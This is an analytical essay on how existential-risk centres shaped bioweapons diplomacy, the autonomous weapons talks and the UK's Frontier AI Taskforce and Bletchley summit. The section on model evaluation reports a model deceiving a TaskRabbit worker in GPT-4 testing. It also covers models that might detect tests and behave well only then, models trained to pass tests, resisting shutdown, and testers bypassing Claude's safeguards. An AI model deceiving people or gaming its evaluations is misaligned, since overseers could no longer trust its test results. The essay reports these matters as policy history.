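In *The Precipice*, published in March 2020, Toby Ord illustrated this neglect by putting the Biological Weapons Convention's budget at $1.4 million a year, less than that of an average McDonald's restaurant. Within days, the careers charity 80,000 Hours repeated the comparison in *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). The piece included it in a list of surprising or important facts from the book, and noted that the convention had "just four employees". It also reported that an extract from the book about pandemics was the most-read article on the *Guardian*'s US site on launch day.

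The comparison holds if a restaurant's budget means its annual spending, but not if it means its profit. A typical McDonald's in the United States then sold nearly $3 million worth of food a year, and most of that goes on ingredients, wages and rent. The figure of four employees is slightly doubtful, since the support unit had only three permanent posts in 2020. The count may have included someone on temporary funding.

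The implications of this comparison are less clear. The Biological Weapons Convention's $1.4 million budget pays for meetings and a secretariat, and excludes what governments spend at home on laboratory security or disease surveillance. Ord proposed bringing the convention into line with the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has its own inspectors, by giving it a budget of $80 million (57 times as much), staff to match and the power to investigate suspected breaches. But the budget is small largely because governments never agreed to have inspectors, and a bigger budget would not by itself persuade them to accept inspections.

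Accepting donations can require consensus among member states of the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). In August 2026 they discussed a trust fund to help poorer countries with peaceful biology. The United States objected to wording that would have let bodies other than member states, such as the EU, pay into the fund, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Every other delegation that spoke wanted to allow such contributions.

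### What outsiders can do in Geneva

Researchers and campaigners have no vote at the convention's meetings and cannot propose amendments. They have four main ways to take part:

- They can make a statement, usually in a slot set aside for non-governmental groups.
- They can hold side events, often over lunch, where diplomats hear about a new technology or proposal.
- They can write a working paper, although it enters the official record only if a government submits it.
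- They can advise delegations privately, or give a technical presentation if the chair invites them.

Outside advice can be valuable because many delegations are small. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) argues that outside groups can explain scientific developments in terms that delegates can act on. Governments also bring in experts themselves. Canada, France, Kazakhstan, the Philippines, the UK and the EU helped pay for 33 experts from developing countries to attend the August 2026 session.

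The Tianjin guidelines, a biosecurity code for scientists, show that an idea with a powerful sponsor and respectable scientific backing can reach international negotiations but may still stall there. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and a network of science academies completed the code in 2021, and China promoted it at the Biological Weapons Convention. In August 2026 delegates were still arguing over one sentence about the code, and nobody was discussing whether it would make laboratories safer. The United States proposed deleting the sentence, while Iran wanted states to "take note" of the guidelines. China pointed out that an earlier text had said "endorse" and refused to accept anything weaker than "acknowledge".

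### The part played by FHI and CSER

Piers Millett knew the Biological Weapons Convention better than anyone else at the centres. He had been deputy head of its support unit before he joined FHI, so he understood both the science and the procedure. Catherine Rhodes, CSER's executive director, specialised in international rules for biotechnology. Delegates plausibly found their expertise useful, but FHI's own contribution is harder to isolate because Millett had gained much of his knowledge and many of his contacts at the UN.

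The main public claim of influence for CSER comes from a 2021 University of Cambridge submission about the centre, which says its researchers contributed to the convention's annual meetings in 2017 and 2018 and to UN "negotiations" on autonomous weapons in 2018. The only evidence it lists is the final report of a UN meeting. Such reports record who attended but do not show that anyone took their advice, and the university names no speaker, proposal or result. The word "negotiations" is also too strong, since eight years later governments were still arguing about whether to begin negotiating on autonomous weapons.

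The 2017 meeting was difficult for a technical adviser to influence. Hart reports in *Biological arms control* that the most divisive issue was whether the next programme of annual meetings should mention a legally binding agreement as a goal. Governments had been divided over such an agreement since the protocol failed. A researcher's explanation of what a new gene-editing method makes possible does not settle whether governments should let foreign inspectors into their laboratories.

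CSER also reached the same officials in other ways. The university lists a November 2018 meeting on high-impact biological threats at Wilton Park, the UK Foreign Office's conference centre. CSER reports that members of its expert group on catastrophic risks, on which Clarissa Rios Rojas worked, later collaborated with the convention, but it gives no details.

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), founded in 2001, is a much more established participant. It has a team devoted to biological policy, whereas biological weapons were one subject among many at FHI and CSER. CSER researchers contributed to a project between NTI and the biosecurity group at St Catharine's College, Cambridge, to which Rhodes belonged. Lord Browne, NTI's vice-chair, wrote in a testimonial for the university that the collaboration had "significantly increased their respective influences" on biosecurity policy. Browne was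 a visiting researcher at CSER at around the same time, so he had ties to both sides of the partnership.

Millett later became the first head of an organisation that NTI had created to promote safeguards in biotechnology, including the screening of DNA orders. In 2014, FHI had asked governments to make such screening compulsory. Millett may have put more of FHI's ideas into practice through his career than FHI did through its contributions in Geneva, though by then the ideas were just as much NTI's.

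### The 2022 Review Conference and after

Member states review the Biological Weapons Convention about every five years. At the December 2022 review conference, ten months after Russia invaded Ukraine, they unexpectedly agreed to create a working group on strengthening the convention. The group's seven subjects include new science, transparency, and compliance and verification. They also proposed two permanent mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and the other to help countries cooperate on peaceful uses of biology. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided, later said the agreement had broken "a 21-year-old deadlock".

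Ord's three requests were largely unmet. The support unit gained one post. Verification returned to the agenda, but nobody received the power to investigate. The budget remained far below $80 million.

The proposed science mechanism is closer to CSER's interests, since it would regularly warn governments about new technology, and CSER had urged the House of Lords to use foresight for much the same purpose. But science academies and several governments had wanted something similar for years, and Covid-19 had shown every delegation how much harm a disease could do. Bencini called the result "a collective achievement". No public evidence connects any part of it specifically to FHI or CSER.

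The working group then had to turn the proposals into detailed recommendations. It must adopt its report by consensus before a review conference or special conference can act on it, according to the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025). OscarD, an observer from the effective altruism movement, left the December 2023 meetings thinking the convention was "dysfunctional and slow" and of little use against biological risks, according to *Reflections on the Biological Weapons Convention* (2023). A year later, one member state undid much of the year's progress on the last evening of a session, according to an article excerpted by Longterm Wiki.

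The December 2025 session also ended without a report. Delegates had reached page 21 of a 29-page draft and agreed on about half the text. Guthrie complained that Iran kept proposing amendments that no other delegation had supported in earlier discussions.

The two mechanisms are politically linked, and delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other. Many importing countries want fewer restrictions on the biological equipment and materials they can buy, while exporting countries want to keep control over what they sell. The science body that most interests existential-risk researchers therefore depends on a bargain about aid and trade, where their expertise has little influence.

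CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that delegates had agreed at least informally on 93.5 per cent of the draft by the end of August 2026. They had worked through some very small points, such as whether "biannually" meant twice a year or every two years, which involved searching documents in six languages.

But the percentage is based on the number of words, regardless of how hard they are to agree on, and every agreed paragraph is provisional until states accept the whole report. At the start of the August session, the chair, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, had set aside two of the most divisive subjects, including whether the new activities should themselves run by consensus.

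The group's last five days of talks were due on 7–11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Bencini was optimistic but warned that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Meyer warned that even with an agreement, decisions might have to wait for the following review conference in 2032 unless the 2027 conference could put some into effect at once.

### Slaughterbots and the campaign for a treaty

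Advisers to the Biological Weapons Convention can assume that every government at least claims to oppose biological weapons, but several armies want autonomous weapons. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of human-rights and disarmament groups, began seeking a ban on them in 2013, the year before FLI launched. Governments first discussed the subject in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary bombs.

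FLI contributed mainly by publicising the views of people who build AI. In July 2015 it published an open letter from AI and robotics researchers calling for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control. Thousands signed it. In 2018 FLI published a pledge not to take part in developing or using lethal autonomous weapons. Google DeepMind was among the companies that signed.

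*Slaughterbots*, a short film that FLI made with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, reached a much larger audience, drawing millions of views online. It opens with a salesman on stage showing off a drone that fits in his palm. The drone recognises a face, flies at the target's head and sets off a small explosive charge. Unknown attackers then use swarms of these drones to kill politicians and student activists. At the end, Russell says the film combines technologies that already exist. Campaigners showed it to diplomats in Geneva in November 2017, during the first meeting of the official expert group on autonomous weapons.

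Paul Scharre, a former US soldier who studies military technology, called the film misleading. He argued that governments were unlikely to mass-produce such drones for terrorists to obtain, and that defenders could use nets, jamming and other countermeasures. Russell and his colleagues replied that countries were already developing the component technologies and that cheap weapons tend to spread. They added that defences would have to work nearly everywhere because an attacker can choose an undefended crowd.

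Neither side's argument depends on the drones threatening human survival. FLI's campaign departed from the centres' core subject, existential risk, to address a danger that the public could picture.

### Large majorities at the UN

In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons, by 152 votes to four. A second passed a year later by 166 votes to three and led to consultations in New York in 2025. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee supported a resolution that called for negotiations on an instrument, according to the International Committee of the Red Cross, quoted in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

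FLI had helped to keep attention on autonomous weapons. It released a second film in 2021, and Jaan Tallinn gave a keynote at the Austrian government's conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024. But Austria led the work on the resolutions, and the Red Cross, the UN Secretary-General and the older campaign had all pressed for binding rules. The votes also came during wars in which drones had become common, so delegates could see the danger without FLI's films.

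Even so, publicity probably gave ministers outside the disarmament field something that specialist advice could not, a simple account of what they were being asked to prevent. A vote in New York gave them an easy way to respond. The science mechanism of the Biological Weapons Convention has no comparable public campaign, and a film about it would be hard to make. The best-known attempt to interest the public in the convention is Ord's line about McDonald's, which leaves people feeling that something is wrong but not knowing what their government should accept.

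However, voting for a resolution does not oblige a state to give anything up, and the states most likely to build the weapons can ignore it. The campaign therefore still had to return to the talks in Geneva.

### The November 2026 conference

The 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons held their review conference in the week ending 21 November 2026. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement on autonomous weapons by the end of that year. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations, and around 100 countries favoured binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

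After spending hours of its final session on a few words, the conference agreed that a group of government experts would "elaborate" an instrument over two years. The experts may recommend a binding protocol or something voluntary. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement and said that the path to a binding agreement was still open. In CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), Max Tegmark, one of FLI's founders, accuses states of agreeing that it is enough "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

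Both have a point. For the first time the experts have a deadline and an instrument to produce, and leaving its legal status unclear may be necessary to keep Russia and the United States in the talks. But when the two years end, the same governments could still block a binding text under the same rule.

Meyer also spoke for Brazil at this conference, three months after he had struggled to get the biological weapons report agreed. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," he told reporters. Russia's procedural objections hindered both sets of talks. They led to the cancellation of several formal meetings on conventional weapons in November, and at the Biological Weapons Convention, objections over how observers might take part had reduced the annual meetings to formalities since 2022. FLI's approach produced far more public support than the centres' technical work, but neither persuaded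 the objecting governments to drop their objections.

### Going round the consensus rule

Campaigners have a precedent for moving negotiations out of a deadlocked forum. When talks on landmines under the conventional weapons treaty produced only weak restrictions in 1996, Canada and other governments that favoured a full ban negotiated one elsewhere. The following year, 122 countries signed it, but the United States, Russia and China did not join. InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to prepare a similar process for autonomous weapons.

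A treaty negotiated outside the consensus forum in Geneva could be strict, because only willing governments would write it. It would not bind the main producers unless they later joined, but it might still make autonomous weapons harder to sell or to defend in public. FLI's publicity could matter more than it did in Geneva, since such a treaty depends on how many governments are willing to go ahead without the military powers.

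A few delegates to the Biological Weapons Convention have begun to discuss moving some of their work elsewhere too. Guthrie thinks the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, would be the obvious choice. It could cover investigations of alleged attacks and the scientific advice they need. It also has no article on peaceful cooperation, so moving the science mechanism there would separate it from the dispute over aid and trade. But the protocol does not ban countries from developing or stockpiling the weapons, so its inspectors could investigate an attack, but a secret programme like the Soviet one would still fall under the convention.

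## The UK Frontier AI Taskforce and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the UK government regarded a catastrophe caused by AI as a remote possibility. By November it employed a team of researchers to test AI models for dangerous abilities. The UK, 27 other countries and the EU had also signed a warning that the most capable models might cause "catastrophic" harm. The existential-risk centres supplied few of the people behind these changes. They contributed more to the idea behind the tests, which they had developed with researchers at AI companies.

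### From the white paper to the summit

| Date in 2023 | Event | Part played by the centres | Others involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | White paper on regulating AI | No clear role | Ministers and civil servants |
| March | Open letter calling for a pause in AI training | FLI published it | AI researchers and technology executives signed |
| 24 April | £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce | No clear role | Prime minister, technology department, the investor Matt Clifford |
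| 24 May | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of three AI companies | No clear role | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic |
| 30 May | Statement on the risk of extinction from AI | Some founders and staff signed | The Center for AI Safety published it; company heads signed |
| 18 June | Ian Hogarth becomes the Taskforce's chair | No clear role | Prime minister and technology secretary |
| 7 September | Taskforce adds "Frontier AI" to its name | CLTR and GovAI had co-written papers on frontier models | AI companies, national security officials |
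| 1–2 November | Summit at Bletchley Park | FLI, CLTR and GovAI attended | Governments, companies, other researchers |
| November | AI Safety Institute replaces the Taskforce | A former GovAI manager became its technology chief | Civil servants, researchers from companies and universities |

In the white paper, ministers planned to leave AI to existing regulators and briefly described existential risk as high impact but low probability. FLI's letter, published the same month, made the subject front-page news but had no visible effect on the government's first large decision about advanced AI, which was to spend £100 million on a taskforce.

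Ministers had announced the Taskforce in March, in an update to the Integrated Review. They mainly wanted to give the UK AI capabilities of its own and spread the technology through the economy, according to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce to help UK build and adopt*. They planned to spend the £100 million on infrastructure for AI models and on buying AI for public services, with the first pilots within six months. Safety was part of the plan, largely because the public and businesses would need to trust the technology before they used it. The centres therefore cannot be credited with securing the money, but its purpose changed over the next two months.

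Much of the pressure for that change came from people in the AI business. In April Hogarth, a technology investor with a stake in Anthropic, warned in the *Financial Times* that a race to build "God-like AI" could destroy humanity. On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They discussed risks from disinformation to "existential threats", according to their joint statement in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023). Hassabis also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI posed an existential threat, according to the *New Statesman* (2026).

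TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) gives a fuller account of the May meeting, citing two people who knew about it. They said that after a polite talk about the economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by asking why they had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, did not publish that statement until six days later, so the three men may already have signed it, or the sources may have combined two conversations. Either way, the prime minister was hearing about extinction from the heads of the companies building the technology.

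By the time Sunak announced the summit in June, hundreds of scientists and executives had signed the statement and policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Later that month he put Hogarth in charge of the Taskforce. Safety research was now "a key focus", and the companies had promised to let officials test their models early, according to the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*. Hogarth agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies that built such models or safety tools for them.

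The centres had a better chance to influence the summit over the summer, while officials were deciding what it should cover. In July, staff from CLTR and GovAI published a paper with people from DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft on how to regulate "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. They discussed requiring developers to obtain a licence. CLTR presented the paper at Downing Street to the prime minister's AI advisers and senior officials from the technology department. In September the government said the summit would concentrate on frontier AI, and renamed the Taskforce. A minister told the UK Parliament that the new name was meant to acknowledge the Taskforce's work on systems that might threaten "public safety and global security".

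The paper plausibly shaped the terms officials used, but AI companies were also promoting the word "frontier", and four of them founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023. The government left out the paper's most demanding proposal, licensing.

### How an idea about testing reached Whitehall

The Taskforce's main job became testing models for abilities that could cause mass harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) had set out the reasoning. It counted a risk as extreme if it could, for example, kill tens of thousands of people, do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage or start a war between states. This threshold is much lower than the 800 million deaths of a global catastrophe, and a government could adopt it without taking a view on human extinction.

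Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to find out whether a model could do extreme harm and whether it was inclined to. Tests of "dangerous capabilities" assess ability. The nine examples include finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, helping someone build a weapon, deceiving people, and "self-proliferation", in which a model copies itself to other machines and earns money to keep running. "Alignment" tests assess inclination, such as whether a model resists being shut down or pursues goals that nobody gave it. Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it misbehaves. Its developer would then need very strong safeguards and very strong evidence of good behaviour before releasing it.

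Before training a large model, a developer would look for warning signs in smaller ones. If it found them, it might delay the training run or train a weaker model. It would test the new model at intervals during training and again before release, then widen access gradually while watching for problems. Outside researchers and auditors would also run tests, because a company has an incentive to interpret its own results favourably.

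ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, had already tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their release. During the GPT-4 tests, the team had the model write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs.

Shevlane and colleagues admitted that a test that found no danger would prove little. Testers can miss abilities they did not think to look for, and a model that can detect a test might behave well only during the test. A company could also train a model to pass, much as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions tests. Officials who trusted the results too much might allow a dangerous release.

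They suggested four steps for governments:

- track dangerous abilities as they develop
- invest in outside testing
- make external audits compulsory for the most capable models
- use the results in regulation, so that companies do not release models that pose extreme risks

The UK took the first two, and has passed no law to carry out the others.

Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic. Four worked at the centres or their host university: Ben Garfinkel and Markus Anderljung of GovAI, Jess Whittlestone of CLTR and Shahar Avin at Cambridge. The two groups overlapped, since the DeepMind authors included Allan Dafoe, who had founded GovAI, and Sebastian Farquhar, the former director of GPP. By 2023 some of the centres' best-known people were doing similar work inside the companies, and it is impossible to tell from the paper which ideas came from the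 centres and which from the companies.

Four people who had co-written the paper then worked with the Taskforce. Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano joined its advisory board, Divya Siddarth came on secondment from a non-profit, and Jade Leung left OpenAI to join the staff. None of the centres' earlier briefs had been so closely connected to a government programme. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) also argued for tests by a "neutral third party" so that companies would not be "marking their own homework". Belfield and colleagues at CSER had used almost the same phrase to the European Commission three years before, but it is a common British expression, so the similarity does not show that Hogarth had read their work.

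A testing programme might well have started without the centres. The companies and ARC Evals were already running such tests, and the UK's security agencies had their own reasons to find out whether a chatbot could help a terrorist. The centres had spent years explaining why governments should care about these dangers, so officials who became interested in 2023 could turn to them for a worked-out plan.

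### Who went into government

When Hogarth arrived in June, the technology department employed one researcher with frontier AI experience, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had interrupted his Cambridge doctorate to join in April. Hogarth wrote that Rajkumar had "materially influenced" many of the government's plans for AI safety. Ollie Ilott became the Taskforce's director. He was a civil servant from the prime minister's private office who had earlier run the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team.

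Hogarth measured his research team's growth by its members' combined years of experience in frontier AI, which rose from three to 50 in 11 weeks and to 150 in another seven. This figure shows how fast he could recruit but does not measure the quality of the team's tests. His early recruits had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and three American safety organisations. Yarin Gal, the research director, came from a machine-learning group at Oxford, and David Krueger, who helped plan the research, came from one at Cambridge. Neither group was part of FHI or CSER.

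Three of the seven members of the first advisory board worked in national security, including the head of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency. The other four were Bengio, Christiano, a senior doctor and Matt Clifford. Clifford, who co-founded the start-up investor Entrepreneur First, was also one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit.

At least three people with posts at the centres also worked for the government or were preparing to:

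- Jade Leung had run partnerships at GovAI while it was still part of FHI, and later led OpenAI's work on governing highly capable AI. She joined the Taskforce in October 2023 and became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute.
- Jess Whittlestone, CLTR's head of AI policy, was arranging a secondment of one day a week to the technology department in August 2023. Meanwhile, she advised several of its policy teams informally.
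- Markus Anderljung, GovAI's head of policy, had earlier been a specialist adviser to the Cabinet Office.

Leung had the most influential post. Perrigo (2024) reported in *Jade Leung* that she took a large pay cut to accept it and that her main duty was to design and oversee the tests. Her career makes it hard to divide the credit between the centres and the companies, since she learned much of the subject at Oxford and came to the government from OpenAI.

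The Taskforce had 11 partner organisations by the end of October, but none of the existential-risk research centres was among them. The partners included RAND, an American research institute; Gryphon Scientific, which specialised in biosecurity; and Apollo Research, which studied how people might lose control of AI. In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced the arrival of Leung and of Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's work on machine-learning ethics and would help to assess AI's effects on society. The team therefore included more than existential-risk researchers, though several of its partners shared those researchers' concerns.

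### The dispute over a donor network

In September 2023 journalists described a network of organisations with shared donors, mostly from the effective altruism movement, that had helped turn Sunak's attention towards existential risk. They found that three of the Taskforce's first four partners had received money from such donors. Mhairi Aitken of the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for AI research, called the focus on existential risk a dangerous distraction from regulating harms that AI was already causing. She also worried that the Taskforce was prioritising industry voices.

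Luke Kemp, a research affiliate at CSER, said there had been a push to move people from existential-risk organisations straight into policymaking. He had objected to secondments because he doubted that outsiders could trust the centres as fair regulators or scholars if the centres had such close ties to the bodies they wanted to regulate.

A government spokesperson disputed that the effective altruism movement had influenced its AI policy. The government said that Clifford was "not part of the core" movement, though he had urged attendees at an effective altruism conference in June to consider jobs or secondments in government. A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, one of the donors, said that many groups it funded supported strong regulation over the objections of industry. Whittlestone said that she shared the worry about companies dominating the debate and had pressed for more independent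 experts at the summit. GovAI declined to comment.

Haydn Belfield of CSER said the centres had been petitioning the government for years and he was not sure they had become any better at it. "I just think the world's gotten worse," he said. If he was right, ChatGPT explains more of the change in 2023 than the centres' skill at lobbying does.

Other critics focused on financial interests. Byline Times (2023) asked the technology department whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, where he had worked until 2021, and got no response. Campaigners at The Citizens pointed out in *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) that two of DeepMind's founders, Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, had invested in Clifford's company, Entrepreneur First. Clifford was on sabbatical from the company while he worked for Sunak. None of this proves that anyone acted improperly, but the government was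 asking people with past or present ties to AI companies to help it decide how closely to watch those companies.

The critics showed that the network existed and had access to ministers, but not that a donor or a centre had determined a particular decision. The results in 2023 also suited the companies better than the centres. Officials could test models only if the companies agreed, and the government never introduced the licences that CLTR and GovAI had discussed.

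### A hundred guests and an open letter

Clifford announced in October that the summit would have only 100 guests. They came from governments, AI companies, universities and civil society. Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, and Elon Musk attended. The guest list included FLI, CLTR and GovAI, but also groups more concerned with AI's present effects, such as the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute.

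On 30 October, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including trade unions and human rights groups, sent Sunak an open letter calling the summit "a missed opportunity". *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023) set out the complaint of the letter's organisers that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities that AI affected most, while letting large companies shape the rules. They also called it a "closed-door event" that was "overly focused" on remote existential risks, in a passage that the international trade union federation UNI Global Union quoted.

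According to Verdict, Clifford had already said that the guest list was short because the venue was small. This does not explain the choice of guests, since a hundred places would have left room for more unions if the organisers had wanted them.

The complaint about existential risk was partly fair. The government had limited the summit to frontier AI, so software that unfairly rejects job applicants was mostly outside its scope. But the Taskforce's 10-minute demonstrations on the first day covered societal harm as well as misuse, loss of human control and unpredictable progress. According to GO-Science, the office that had published Beckstead and Ord's chapter in 2014, more than 50 experts also helped government scientists write a background paper on the future of frontier AI.

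The AI Now Institute, which shared AlgorithmWatch's worry about distraction from present harms, later noted that the companies had quickly changed their position. Altman had told the US Congress that regulation was essential, but within 15 months OpenAI was lobbying against what the institute called a minor safety provision. The change suggests that the companies' support for action in 2023 was not a reliable sign they would accept binding rules.

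### What the countries signed

In the weeks before the summit, Sunak personally pressed other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm", according to *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023). He largely succeeded. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned that frontier models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Its signatories included China, India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia, the United States and the EU.

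The Bletchley Declaration expressed most concern about cyber-attacks, biotechnology and disinformation. It also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", the problem that a European expert group had moved into a footnote four years earlier. It did not mention extinction or existential risk. Its wording was closer to the UK's usual language about extreme risks than to FLI's, which probably made it easier for 28 countries to accept.

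The Declaration imposed no specific obligations, deadlines, inspections or penalties. Governments resolved to cooperate on frontier risks, support a network of scientific research, keep talking and meet again in 2024. They said that developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans, as far as was appropriate in context. Each country could still classify risks in its own way, under its own laws.

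Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, by then running CSER's programme on AI, called the declaration "an important step forward" in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (2023). Other observers wanted more detail, according to ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval*. The declaration was a major success in setting the agenda, but it changed little policy except where governments took further action.

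The most useful thing to follow the summit was a scientific report, which became the *International AI Safety Report*. As host, the UK commissioned Bengio to chair it, with advice from a panel of representatives from the attending countries, according to the UK government. Governments that disagreed about regulation could support the report because it left the choice of policy to them.

Over the following summits, safety, Sunak's original subject, became one item on a much longer agenda. In Seoul in May 2024, companies as well as governments made voluntary commitments on frontier models. France called its summit in February 2025 the "AI Action Summit" and gave more attention to investment, and the UK and the United States declined to sign the final statement. India hosted an "AI Impact Summit" a year later.

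### Testing without legal powers

The AI Safety Institute outlasted the attention that led to its creation. Sunak announced it on 26 October 2023 as a permanent home for the Taskforce's work. With £100 million in public money, it had about ten times the budget of its American counterpart. By January 2025 it had tested 16 models, at least three of them before release.

The Institute had no power to demand access to a model. The companies had promised Sunak "early or priority access" without settling the details. Officials first asked for the weights, the numbers learned in training that make up a model. Having them would have let officials study how the model worked internally. The companies refused to consider it. A model's weights are its developer's most valuable property, and giving them to one government would make it harder to refuse others. Officials dropped the request and privately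 admitted that it had been a mistake.

The testers settled for sending the models questions through the companies' own computers. A company that could see the questions might adjust its model to pass, so the companies agreed not to keep records of the tests or make individual testers identify themselves. The testers agreed not to type in classified information. To find out whether a model could help someone with a dangerous virus, they could ask about a harmless one that needed the same laboratory skills.

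In joint tests, the Institute and its American counterpart found that a version of Claude did better than any earlier model they had tested at software tasks that might speed up AI research. Testers could also "routinely" get round its safeguards. But the Institute often did not disclose its findings or whether the companies had acted on them, so outsiders could not tell how much safer the tests had made the models. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, told TIME that the science was too weak for testers to rule out every danger. Shevlane and colleagues had given much the same warning in 2023.

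The Institute also began to work out "capability thresholds", levels of AI ability that would indicate a severe risk and might justify stricter regulation. This work would bring the Institute closer to meeting the paper's last recommendation, but only Parliament could attach legal consequences to a threshold.

### From safety to security

Labour won the July 2024 general election after promising "binding regulation" for the few companies developing the most powerful models. Once in office, ministers became more interested in what AI could do for the economy. They agreed on their commitment to AI at a cabinet meeting that November, where Patrick Vallance, by then science minister, introduced Hassabis as the guest speaker. Hassabis, the head of a leading AI company, had also advised the government directly under an earlier prime minister, on a different subject.

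In February 2025 the government renamed the body the AI Security Institute and stressed that it would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". Hogarth, still its chair, said the focus had been on security "from the start". But Fortune (2025) noted that Sunak had also asked it to study harms to society, and that the institute had invited grant applications on topics such as bias in transport and emergency services. The change disappointed critics of Bletchley's narrow agenda much more than it hurt the centres, because biological weapons and cyber-attacks, which the centres had warned about since 2014, still counted as security.

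In 2026, Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous to release, and the Institute was the only non-American body that could examine it. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the Institute warned publicly within a week that Mythos could break into critical infrastructure that had previously been secure. Three years earlier, no government had a team that could have produced such a warning. The Institute was able to issue it because Anthropic had chosen to give it access to the model.

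By August 2026 the government was planning another AI taskforce modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce. *The new AI taskforce should have one mission*, from the think tank British Progress, attributed the Vaccine Taskforce's success partly to clear targets, a protected budget and the power to act across several departments. The Institute has never had comparable powers over AI companies. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of 7 September 2026 listed no frontier AI bill, so the Institute still depended on the companies' consent.

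## Funding, patrons and access

The centres each had a few dozen staff at most, but they got hearings in Westminster, Brussels and the UN. Private donors paid for the time researchers spent with officials, and people who could not judge the research themselves were reassured by its association with Oxford and Cambridge. The centres also had allies in the House of Lords and employed former civil servants. They faced little competition because hardly anyone else studied human extinction professionally.

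### Money from a few donors

Jaan Tallinn, who made his money from Skype, gave the donation that set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). Fortune (2020) traces his worries about AI to his early investment in DeepMind. Two American donors, Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz, then paid for CSER's workshops, fundraising and media work. When CSER announced their gifts, it also reported that the European Research Council had rejected its application for a research grant in the final round. Private money therefore kept the centre running before it had the support of a major public funder.

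Much of Tallinn's later giving went through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which assesses grant applications and advises donors on which to fund. SFF started in 2019 with about $2 million that originally came from him. Tallinn (2025) reports in *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* that his donations funded $51 million of grants in 2024.

The other main donor was Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, whose backers include the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy lists eight grants to FHI, totalling about $20.4 million. The table shows some of the grants that mattered most to the centres' government work.

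| Date | Donor | Recipient | Amount | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FLI | $250,000 | General support |
| July 2018 | Open Philanthropy | FHI | $12.25 million | Research and training |
| 2019 | SFF | CSER | $90,000 in two grants | General support |
| 2021 | Tallinn, through SFF | CSER | $145,000 | General support |
| 2021 | Tallinn, through SFF | APPG for Future Generations | $171,000 | General support |
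| 2021 | Tallinn, through SFF | CLTR | $1.9 million in two grants | General support |
| 2023 | FLI, through SFF | CLTR | $769,000 | General support |
| 2024 | Tallinn, through SFF | CLTR | $1.08 million | General support |

The largest grant paid mainly for research. Open Philanthropy says in *Future of Humanity Institute* that the 2018 money was for work on AI, biosecurity and "macrostrategy", the study of what most affects humanity's long-term future. The grant also helped FHI keep its biosecurity researchers and its AI governance programme. People from both advised governments, so a research grant could pay the salary of someone who gave evidence to Parliament.

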